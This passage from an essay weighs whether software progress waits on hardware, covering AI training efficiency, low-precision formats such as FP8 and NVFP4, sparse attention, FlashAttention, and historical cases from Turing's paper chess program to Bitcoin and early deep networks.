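Anson Ho, who led the study behind the figure of 22,000, discussed an earlier version of the paper for the research group Epoch AI in 2026. He found the case for scale dependence persuasive but not conclusive. One of his objections was that the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the paper had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude, and the exponents might change over that range. The current version still relies on a very long extrapolation.

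The result is sensitive to small errors in the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledged that tuning large LSTMs more carefully might narrow the gap, since far more work has gone into learning how to scale Transformers.

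Earlier estimates provide a partial check. At the compute budgets of 2017, the paper puts the Transformer's advantage at about 77, close to the 60 in the study of published models. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, another study estimated an advantage of 20 to 50, while the formula above gives about 130. The advantage probably grows with scale, but the figure for 2023 could easily be several times too high or too low.

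Ho also objected that better data might explain much of the progress. Ho's rough best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year for all training. At that rate, it would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, yet their designs are not very different. Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data.

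In distillation, developers save compute by training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, just as ECMWF had to run a detailed weather model before it could train a fast one on the results.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The same comparison reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, and a gain that large could cover the missing factor of 6.5. Ho notes evidence against the data explanation: some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But the explanation gains support from a recent year in which AI capabilities improved while training compute grew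 little, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms. He concludes that data and scale both matter but neither fully accounts for the numbers.

### Whether the ideas had to wait for hardware

These tests support one part of the timing claim, that some techniques show their value only on large machines. Knuth's preprocessor made the older solver worse on a 1999 computer and much better on a 2019 one. The flaw in Kaplan's rule hardly showed at the scale of his experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers may overlook important algorithms if they can run only small trials.

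The Transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest experiments, and Stockfish 8 would have been a superb chess program on a 1994 computer. Neither needed modern hardware to be useful. Modern hardware may still have helped people find them, because developers improve chess programs by playing large numbers of test games and improve neural networks by training many trial versions. The tests can't settle this because they measure how well a program runs on a given machine, not when someone could have thought of it.

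### Why the tests don't measure lost detail

Not all the gains from software are evidence for the shortcut claim. Most of the improvements in linear-programming and SAT solvers are exact speed-ups. A modern linear-programming solver finds the same best value as an old one, and a modern SAT solver answers the same yes-or-no question. The chess and Go tests measure how often a program wins, which doesn't show what the program left out of its search.

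If anything, the change from LSTMs to Transformers is evidence against the shortcut claim. An LSTM compresses all the text so far into a fixed amount of memory, while a Transformer keeps a separate record of each word within its range. The Transformer discards less, and it gained more from extra compute. The Chinchilla split does use fewer parameters, but it uses the freed compute to train on more text, and it predicts better with the same total compute.

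Distillation is a better example of a lossy shortcut, because developers accept a slightly less capable model in return for a large saving in computing. DistilBERT's developers could measure the loss by comparing their model with the full one. To test the shortcut claim directly, someone would likewise have to remove a known piece of detail from a working program and measure the computing saved and the accuracy lost.

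## Lower-precision arithmetic and sparse attention in AI models

AI developers run this kind of test when they train the same language model twice on the same text, using fewer digits per number the second time. The number of digits is one measure of detail, and newer AI chips do arithmetic on shorter numbers several times faster.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. It has one bit for the sign, some bits for an exponent e and the rest for a mantissa m. Except for numbers very close to zero, its value is

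± 2^e × (1 + m/2^k)

where k is the number of mantissa bits. The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and the mantissa places it between one power of two and the next. With fewer exponent bits the format covers a narrower range, and with fewer mantissa bits it leaves wider gaps between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | A weight of 0.012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
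| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0120000 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.012001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.012024 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 0.011719 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

BF16, a common format for training, has the same range as FP32 but only two or three significant decimal digits. The FP8 rounding error in this example is about 2 percent. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, so it rounds any value between -0.25 and 0.25 to zero, which would include most of a trained network's weights.

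A shared scale factor can keep small weights from rounding to zero. In NVFP4, a format NVIDIA describes in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each block of 16 numbers shares one scale factor, chosen so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. If the largest is 0.03, the scale is 0.03/6 = 0.005. A weight of 0.012 then becomes 0.012/0.005 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by the scale gives 0.010. The error is 17 percent, compared with 100 percent if the weight had rounded to zero. The 8-bit scale adds only half a bit per number.

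The blocks have to be small because one unusually large number can make the others in its block less accurate. If one weight in the block were 0.3, the scale would be 0.05, and dividing 0.012 by that scale would give 0.24, which rounds to zero. MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32, and its scales can only be powers of two.

Training needs further precautions. At each step the program calculates gradients, which show how to adjust each weight. NVIDIA's method rounds gradients at random, because always rounding 2.4 down to 2 would bias the adjustments. It rounds 2.4 up to 3 with a probability of 40 percent and down to 2 otherwise, so the average result is 2.4. Developers also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small adjustments are not lost. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so a program that kept its weights only in BF16 could add 0.001 to a weight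 of 1 a thousand times without changing it.

### How much speed comes from fewer digits

To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every digit of one with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Dally (2023) reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that a 32-bit whole-number multiplier takes up 12 times the chip area of an 8-bit one and uses nearly 16 times the energy.

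In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), broke down a roughly 5,000-fold increase since 2012 in how fast a single NVIDIA chip can run AI models.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping weights set to zero) | 2 | 8% |
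| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

This comparison counts a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012. Lower-precision number formats and sparsity both give up detail, and together they account for a 64-fold speedup. The other three sources of speedup together account for a factor of 75. Much of the hardware's extra speed therefore comes from giving up detail, whereas the usual argument assumes that hardware speed comes first and shapes what programmers do.

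Estimates of how much lower precision contributes to speed differ. For an earlier 1,000-fold gain, Dally credited number formats with a factor of 16, while The Next Platform credited precision with a factor of four. FP8 has a quarter as many bits as FP32, which would explain the lower figure, but the circuit that multiplies the numbers shrinks by more than a factor of four.

### Training with 8 and 4 bits

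The Chinese company DeepSeek tested 8-bit training in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA's first large 4-bit test followed in 2025, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported a much larger one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods and combined the best parts of each.

| Format and year | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | How much higher the loss was |
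|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 2024 | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| FP8, 2024 | 230 billion | About 0.9 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| MXFP4, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 2.5% |
| NVFP4, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| NVFP4, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| NVFP4, combined method, 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
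| NVFP4, combined method, 2026 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| NVFP4, 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short BF16 runs | Under 0.4% on average |

DeepSeek's 8-bit models performed almost as well as higher-precision ones, and the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. But DeepSeek had to work around a limitation of its NVIDIA H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the running total to 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. It also gave each group of 128 activations (the signals passing through the network) its own scale. When DeepSeek used larger blocks with a shared scale for some of the gradients, training a 16-billion-parameter model failed after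 about 300 billion tokens.

The 4-bit models lost more, though the loss was hard to see in their test scores. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for the 8-bit version. It did slightly better in mathematics and about three points worse in coding, though NVIDIA thought the coding difference might be noise.

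The MXFP4 model's loss was about one percentage point further from BF16's than the NVFP4 model's, and it matched the NVFP4 model's loss after training on 36 percent more text. At that rate, closing NVFP4's own 1.5 percent gap with BF16 would take roughly 60 percent more text. NVIDIA's GB200 chip does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as BF16. If 15 percent of the work stays in BF16, training becomes about 2.8 times faster, or 1.7 times faster after allowing for the extra text. This is a rough estimate, and other steps that stay in higher precision would reduce the speedup, but 4-bit training still seems to reach the same loss sooner.

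All the successful 4-bit runs kept some layers in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training failed after 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. Short tests were also misleading, because the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on.

The smallest 4-bit gap in the table comes from an indirect comparison. NVIDIA copied its partly trained 550-billion-parameter model at three points and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, instead of training a second model entirely in BF16. The copies had already spent trillions of tokens in 4-bit training, so a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better. NVIDIA says earlier work found that such a switch recovers most of the lost accuracy. Training later became unstable,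 and switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so 4-bit precision probably wasn't the cause.

### How many digits are worth keeping

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models to find the best number of bits for a given computing budget. They found that a model with fewer bits behaves like one with fewer parameters. With N parameters and P bits per number,

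effective parameters = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because the weights, the activations and the stored results of attention each lose accuracy.

"Scaling Laws for Precision" assumes that training cost is proportional to N × P × the number of tokens, where N is the number of parameters and P is the precision in bits. For a fixed budget and amount of text, N × P is also fixed, so the best P maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³/P, where γ is a fitted constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3P/γ = e^(P/γ) − 1, so P ≈ 1.9γ. The paper estimates the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, which would make γ about 4.

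| Bits | Parameters for the same budget | Effective parameters if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | N | 0.95N |
| 8 | 2N | 1.29N |
| 4 | 4N | 1.01N |

The formula for the best P doesn't include the computing budget. If the formula is right, a developer with a faster machine should keep the same number of bits and use the extra computing for more parameters and text. If the model's size is fixed, however, the best number of bits rises with the logarithm of the budget. This supports the abundance claim for a fixed target and resembles the earlier model in which the best amount of detail rises with computing power.

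Kumar and colleagues also tested rounding a finished model's weights to save memory when people use it. Rounding did more damage to models that had trained on more text, and eventually extra training made the rounded model worse, possibly because longer training packs more information into each weight. Using more computing power for training can therefore make this shortcut more harmful.

The largest model in these experiments had 1.7 billion parameters, and the formula comes from tests with whole-number formats. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits floating-point training poorly at low precision. The formula also doesn't cover NVFP4's fine-grained scales and other corrections, so its results don't show whether 8 bits or 4 is best for a large model. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) says that low-precision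 training is still understood mostly empirically.

### Attention and how to skip most of it

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets it use earlier words directly. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, which gives a score s for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

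weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (sum of e^(s_i) over all tokens i)

and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, which is 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. The program also has to store the key and value of every token.

Sparse attention compares each query with only some of the keys. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025, uses a small scoring network that takes little compute to pick at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and does the full calculation only for those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that skips more than 98 percent of the full comparisons for the last token. The network still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, but each score takes much less computation than a full comparison.

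DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp uses sparse attention. It was trained to match V3.1-Terminus, an earlier model with full attention, as closely as possible. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. V3.2-Exp scored 79.9 against 80.7 on graduate-level science questions, and 89.3 against 88.4 on a mathematics contest. These differences are small and go both ways, but most of the test questions are short, so the tests may not show whether the sparse model misses an important sentence in a very long document.

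*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses two kinds of attention. In some layers it merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and picks a few of the merged entries, while keeping the most recent tokens separate. In others it merges many more tokens into each entry and compares the query with every merged entry. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for keys and values. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over full attention would be larger. The new models also differ from V3.2 in size, training data and training method, so their better test scores don't show how much merging reduces accuracy.

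Merging the stored entries gives up some of the detail that Transformers had gained over LSTMs. NVIDIA's Nemotron models give up detail in another way. The 8-billion-parameter model has only four attention layers and 24 Mamba layers, which, like an LSTM, compress everything they have read into a fixed amount of memory. In his 2024 slides, Dally rates a pure Mamba model as bad at long texts for that reason and recommends mixing the two types of layer.

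### FlashAttention, an exact speed-up

Programmers can also speed up attention without skipping any comparisons. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, does this by reducing how often the chip moves data. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one set of comparisons produces about 5 billion scores, which take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model makes many such sets. An ordinary program writes the scores to the chip's large but slow main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights to the same memory and reads them back too.

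FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of scores by working through the keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. For each query, it keeps two running totals, the sum of e^s and the sum of e^s times the value. After the last block, it divides the second total by the first, which gives the same weighted average as before. To stop e^s from becoming too large to store, it subtracts the largest score so far from each score, and rescales both totals whenever it finds a larger one.

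The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length. The saving comes from memory, because reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules by Dally's 2023 figures, compared with 5 from a small memory on the chip and 3.7 for a 32-bit multiplication. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with a standard program. They pointed out that many approximate methods reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time. In those cases programmers had given up accuracy to reduce arithmetic, which wasn't the main limit on speed.

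### Whether chips or software came first

Some evidence suggests that hardware for lower-precision training was available before developers made much use of it. According to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), NVIDIA's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, yet no large open-source model had used it. Agrusa and colleagues say that chips with built-in 4-bit formats renewed interest in 4-bit training.

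But chip support wasn't enough to make 8-bit arithmetic work. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier 8-bit methods weren't stable enough to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need for custom code as confirmation. Whether a chip shortage pushed DeepSeek to write that code is a separate question.

Research on shorter numbers also came before the chips built for them. Researchers were training small networks at low precision by the mid-2010s. In 2021 NVIDIA researchers published a method that gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, and later built a test chip for it. Dally told chip engineers that simply moving from 8 bits to 4 would make accuracy "drop precipitously", according to The Next Platform. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, have circuits for 4-bit numbers with shared scales.

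Demand from software also mattered. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt quotes Dally on the growth of language models: "we feel we have to provide for this demand." In its 2024 report, DeepSeek asked chipmakers for more accurate addition and built-in support for group scales, but noted that NVIDIA had already announced finer scaling for Blackwell, so the request can't have caused that feature. DeepSeek later stored many of DeepSeek-V4's weights in 4 bits, even though existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. The immediate benefit was lower memory use, and DeepSeek suggested that future chips could do the multiplication a third more efficiently.

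Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the result in Computer Architecture Today as a feedback loop. Chips favour certain algorithms, which become dominant, and chipmakers then specialise further in them. The history of low-precision arithmetic fits this well. Small experiments showed that networks could tolerate rounding, chipmakers built circuits for it, and large-scale use followed once developers had made training stable. The two influences are hard to separate further because NVIDIA designs the chips, writes much of the software and trains some of the models.

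### Where the saved computing goes

Developers have mostly used the savings for larger projects. Dally's 2024 slides show chips becoming 1,250 times more efficient in 12 years, while the computing used to train a leading model grew about 10 million-fold. The largest model in NVIDIA's published 4-bit training runs grew from 12 billion parameters in September 2025 to 550 billion in June 2026, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model in between. DeepSeek used its savings to routinely handle texts of a million tokens, in a model with more active parameters than its predecessor.

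Low-precision training is good evidence that programmers trade detail for speed, because developers had the extra digits, removed them to save computing, and measured what was lost. But a 4-bit model with four times as many parameters as a 16-bit model stores the same total number of bits. Whether it has less detail depends on whether detail means the precision of each number or the number of parameters.

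## When new techniques appeared relative to the hardware they needed

The commenter who sorted software ideas in the 2010 LessWrong thread used three classes:

- Some ideas came while the computing they needed was unavailable or too expensive, and flourished later. The example was a chess program that Alan Turing could run only with pencil and paper.
- Others came very soon after suitable hardware became cheap, such as the first spreadsheets and web browsers. The commenter thought these ideas were fairly straightforward and that people had only needed a reason to think about them.
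- A third class would contain ideas that nobody had until long after the hardware was cheap. The commenter couldn't think of any.

If the timing claim is right, many ideas should have appeared soon after the hardware they needed. An idea that appeared decades later is still consistent with the claim as worded, but the long delay suggests that something other than hardware was missing.

### How to test whether an idea was obvious

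Almost any idea looks obvious once everyone uses it, so dates are a better test of obviousness than hindsight. If cheap hardware makes an idea obvious, someone should use the idea soon after the hardware arrives, and several people should think of it independently.

A simple model connects the two signs. Suppose people with suitable machines discover an idea at random, on average λ times a year, and news of the first discovery takes T years to reach everyone else. The average wait for the first discovery is 1/λ years, and others make an average of λT more discoveries before the news arrives. If λ is 2 and T is 1, the average wait is six months and others make two more discoveries on average. If λ is 0.1 and T is still 1, the average wait is ten years and a second discovery is unlikely.

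A simple idea can be hard to implement correctly. Binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, appeared in print in 1946, but according to Donald Knuth, the first published version without bugs came out in 1962.

In the table below, "suitable hardware" means machines that could usefully run the technique and were available to the people who wanted to use it. Some of the dates are judgements and could be off by several years.

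| Technique | Idea | Suitable hardware | First convincing use | Lag after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 1948 | Mid-1950s | Late 1950s | A few years |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Early 1930s | 1946 | 1948 | 2 years |
| Spreadsheets on personal computers | 1960s, on mainframes | 1977 | 1979 | 2 years |
| The World Wide Web | 1989 | Late 1980s | 1990 | About 2 years |
| Deep neural networks trained by plain backpropagation | 1960s to 1980s | 2007 | 2010 | 3 years |
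| Peer-to-peer music sharing | Late 1990s | Mid-1990s | 1999 | About 4 years |
| Bitcoin | 2008 | Late 1990s | 2009 | About 10 years |

### Chess on paper and neutrons on ENIAC

Turing and David Champernowne wrote their chess program in 1948. As Friedel and Kasparov (2017) explain in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, the program gave each piece a value, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and added points for features such as mobility and the king's safety. It followed each series of captures until no more were immediately possible. Turing did the arithmetic by hand, taking at least 15 minutes a move, and lost a recorded game in 1952. He died in 1954 before finishing a version for a computer in Manchester, and apparently nobody else turned his rules into a working program until 2004. A modern computer running the program chooses a move in less than five milliseconds.

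The 2004 program's moves differed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places, beginning with the first. Turing moved the king's pawn two squares, which scored 4.2 points under his own rules, although moving it one square scored 4.4. He had probably dismissed the better-scoring move without calculating it. Friedel and Kasparov compare this to alpha-beta pruning, a technique that computer scientists invented about five years later. But Turing's skipping changed the result, whereas alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot affect the final choice. He took this lossy shortcut because he had far too little computing power.

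The Monte Carlo method also appeared before the hardware it needed. It replaces an exact calculation with many random trials. To follow a neutron through the core of a bomb, for example, a program draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and multiplies the average distance between collisions by −ln x to get the distance to the next one. If x is 0.5, the neutron travels 0.69 times the average distance. Further random numbers determine whether it bounces off a nucleus, is absorbed or splits the nucleus. After simulating enough neutrons, the program can estimate how the whole core behaves.

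In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was recovering from an illness and trying to calculate the chance of winning a game of solitaire. He later recalled wondering whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins (quoted in Eckhardt, 1987). According to *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis, 1987), Ulam knew that statistical sampling had fallen out of use because the calculations were long and tedious, and he realised that the new electronic computer ENIAC could revive it. In March 1947 John von Neumann sent a colleague a detailed plan for simulating neutrons. A team ran the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation in April 1948, according to *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope).

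But Enrico Fermi had used the same method in Rome in the early 1930s, with a small mechanical adding machine. He amazed colleagues with accurate predictions of their experiments but never published the method. He had thought of it before electronic computers made it practical on a large scale.

### Why statisticians waited until 1990

Some techniques spread through one field decades before another takes them up. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published a way to simulate a collection of particles at a given temperature, using the Los Alamos computer MANIAC. Their program moves one particle slightly and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. If the energy falls, the program keeps the move. If it rises, the program keeps the move with probability

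e^(−ΔE/kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. When the energy rises by exactly kT, for example, the program keeps the move 37 percent of the time. Over a long run, each arrangement of the particles appears about as often as it would in a real substance. Each arrangement depends only on the one before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain, so the technique became known as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

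*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) reports that the MANIAC computer began running only in early 1952 and that a single calculation took four to five hours. Physicists therefore had the idea for Markov chain Monte Carlo almost as soon as they had a machine that could run it. Statisticians could use the same technique to estimate unknown quantities from data, but most ignored it until Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published an influential paper in 1990.

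Robert and Casella attribute part of the delay to weak computers, since statisticians could not have handled most of today's examples earlier. But they say all the pieces were in place by the mid-1980s. W. K. Hastings had already published a general version for statisticians in 1970. Five years later Julian Besag, who had worked on a closely related method, wrote that it was unlikely to be much help with most problems.

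Another obstacle was distrust of the results. *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2017) explains that successive samples resemble each other, which made it hard to prove when the results were reliable. Tanner and Wong (2011), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, argue that the main obstacle was that statistical problems have a different structure from those in physics, and researchers first had to learn to add extra variables that made sampling easier. Tanner and Wong may overrate the importance of this approach because they helped develop it, but Robert and Casella agree that Tanner and Wong's 1987 paper had essentially the same ingredients as Gelfand and Smith's.

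Other groups used these methods 10 to 30 years before mainstream statisticians did, according to *Bayesian computation* (2015). Many statisticians must have had computers at least as good as the ones those groups started with, so hardware can't explain the whole delay. The case supports the timing claim much more strongly for the technique's invention than for its acceptance.

### Spreadsheets and web browsers

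Electronic spreadsheets are older than personal computers. Rene Pardo and Remy Landau developed a commercial one called LANPAR in 1969. Programmers at Bell Canada and AT&T needed six months to two years to change budget forms with 2,000 cells, according to History of Information's *Rene Pardo & Remy Landau Introduce LANPAR, the First Commercial Electronic Spreadsheet*. Dan Bricklin, who created VisiCalc with Bob Frankston, says in *Additional Material About VisiCalc* that the two already knew of many financial programs that used rows and columns.

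Bricklin tried out his idea without a personal computer. According to the Computer History Museum, he wrote a prototype in spring 1978 on a time-sharing system, in which many users share one large computer. But SF Magazine's *The VisiCalc Dawn* cites his point that earlier tools ran on systems costing more than $1,000 a month, while VisiCalc ran on a machine people could afford to own. VisiCalc went on sale in October 1979, about two years after the Apple II, and sold about a million copies.

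Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, writes that the idea of a spreadsheet program seems obvious in hindsight but was radically new at the time. Older programs could print tables that looked like an accountant's ledger, but VisiCalc let users change one number and immediately see every result that depended on it. Cheap personal machines made that kind of experimenting affordable, so VisiCalc is a good example for the timing claim. Former Apple executive Jean-Louis Gassée recalled dreaming of making something like it ten years earlier, which hints at independent discovery.

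Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web at CERN in March 1989. He started coding in October 1990 and had an editor running by December, according to his timeline, *The rest is history* (1994). He used a NeXT workstation, and Web Development History's *1990 Programming the World Wide Web* quotes him as saying that he could do in a couple of months what would have taken "more like a year" on other computers. The better machine therefore saved him months, but Douglas Engelbart had already demonstrated the idea of linked documents in 1968.

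Several other browsers soon followed, including Viola, Erwise and Mosaic. They are weak evidence of multiple discovery because their developers weren't working independently. Berners-Lee had appealed for help over the internet, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*. Gopher, a menu-based system from the University of Minnesota, is better evidence that people elsewhere were close to the same idea.

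Users still preferred Gopher to the web in 1992. In February 1993 the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for Gopher, and many people switched to the web, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*. Mosaic's first test version came out the same month. Price and better software therefore helped the web succeed, as well as hardware.

### File sharing and Bitcoin as possible late ideas

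The reader who suggested peer-to-peer file sharing in the LessWrong thread thought it could have worked on any computers able to transfer files, at least as early as 1977. Napster, which let people copy music from each other's computers, started in 1999, more than 20 years after processors were fast enough by the reader's estimate.

But the main obstacle was modem speed, not processors. A four-minute song in a typical compressed format of the 1990s is about 31 million bits. A home modem of 1999, at 56,000 bits per second, could download it in about nine minutes. At 300 bits per second, a common modem speed in the late 1970s, it would have taken 28 hours.

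File sharing also needs many users. If one person in a thousand has a particular song, the chance of finding it is about 1 percent with ten other people online and 63 percent with a thousand. With 10,000, finding it is nearly certain. So if hardware includes the network, Napster came soon after the hardware it needed, and free music gave people a strong reason to join. The idea of exchanging files without a central computer was older. Usenet servers had been passing copies of messages to each other since 1980.

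Bitcoin is harder to explain in this way. It is a digital currency whose users keep copies of a shared record of payments, so they don't need a bank. To add a block of payments, a computer must keep guessing until it finds a number that, combined with the block, passes a mathematical test. The computer that finds the number earns new coins. Each block contains a short code calculated from the previous one, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo the guessing for every later block.

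Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity is unknown, published Bitcoin's design in 2008 and started the network in January 2009. All the main parts were at least ten years old. Cryptographers had invented digital signatures in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they invented chained records (1991) and tests that a computer can pass only by making many guesses. In 1998 Wei Dai proposed a similar currency called b-money, but did not fully solve how to get everyone to agree on the record without a central authority.

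The hardware of the late 1990s would probably have been good enough to run Bitcoin. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the guessing to the computing power available, so it would have worked on slower machines. For years the network limited each block to about a megabyte, with a new block about every ten minutes. A modem running at 56,000 bits per second could have downloaded one in under two and a half minutes. Storing a year of full blocks would have taken about 53 gigabytes, too much for most home computers of the time, but early blocks were far smaller.

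Bitcoin also didn't need many users or a high price to start, because it began with a handful of enthusiasts and coins that were worth nothing. The missing part seems to have been the combination of ideas, which makes Bitcoin the best candidate here for the third class. Nobody else is known to have found the same design independently, as the simple model would predict for a rare discovery. But the wait may also have been long because few people were working on the problem.

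### How plain backpropagation came to work

The most important case for AI is the neural network with many layers. Developers train such networks by backpropagation, which measures the output's error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error. Several researchers discovered the method independently between the 1960s and the 1980s, long before computers could train large networks with it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network, which reduces computation by applying the same small set of weights across a whole image.

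For the next two decades most researchers doubted that backpropagation alone could train a network with many ordinary layers, because the correction can shrink as it passes backwards. If each layer halves it, only 1/512 remains after nine layers. Researchers therefore used workarounds, such as training each layer separately first.

Graphics cards changed what researchers could test. Manufacturers designed them to draw video games by doing the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which also suits neural networks. By 2005 researchers had run small networks on these cards, but they had to write each calculation as drawing operations, and the gains were modest. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary calculations in a language similar to C. By 2009 one team had trained convolutional networks about a hundred times faster than on a standard processor.

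Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether large networks failed to learn or just needed more training. They trained networks with ordinary backpropagation on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it got 35 test digits wrong, compared with 39 for the best earlier method, which was more complex. A difference of four errors could easily be chance, but plain backpropagation had at least matched the best methods.

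The training took 114.5 hours on a single graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as a standard processor. The processor alone would have taken about six months. Processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still and would have needed around ten years for the same run, which helps explain why nobody had tried it.

Besides using new hardware, the team stretched and rotated the digits before each pass through the data, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. They took part of this technique from a 2003 paper. Even so, Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several such networks, which together outperformed all previously published methods.

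This also supports the abundance claim, because a faster machine let the team drop workarounds that others had thought necessary. AlexNet, the network that persuaded many more researchers, kept one of the old ways to save computing, a convolutional design. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in 2012 on two graphics cards, using about 1.2 million photographs. In that year's ImageNet competition, its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

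AlexNet needed ImageNet's large collection of photographs, which had existed only since 2009, as well as the chips. It also used newer training techniques, such as randomly switching off units to stop the network from relying too much on any of them. Inventors had the basic method decades before the hardware, but most researchers accepted it only after others combined it with cheap computing and plenty of data. In this case, the timing claim is largely right about when the method was recognized, but wrong about when it was invented.

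### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks lagged behind other approaches for decades because standard processors were slow at the matrix multiplication they depend on, and succeeded when chips built for games turned out to be good at it. Software also held them back, because LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited programs built from logical rules.

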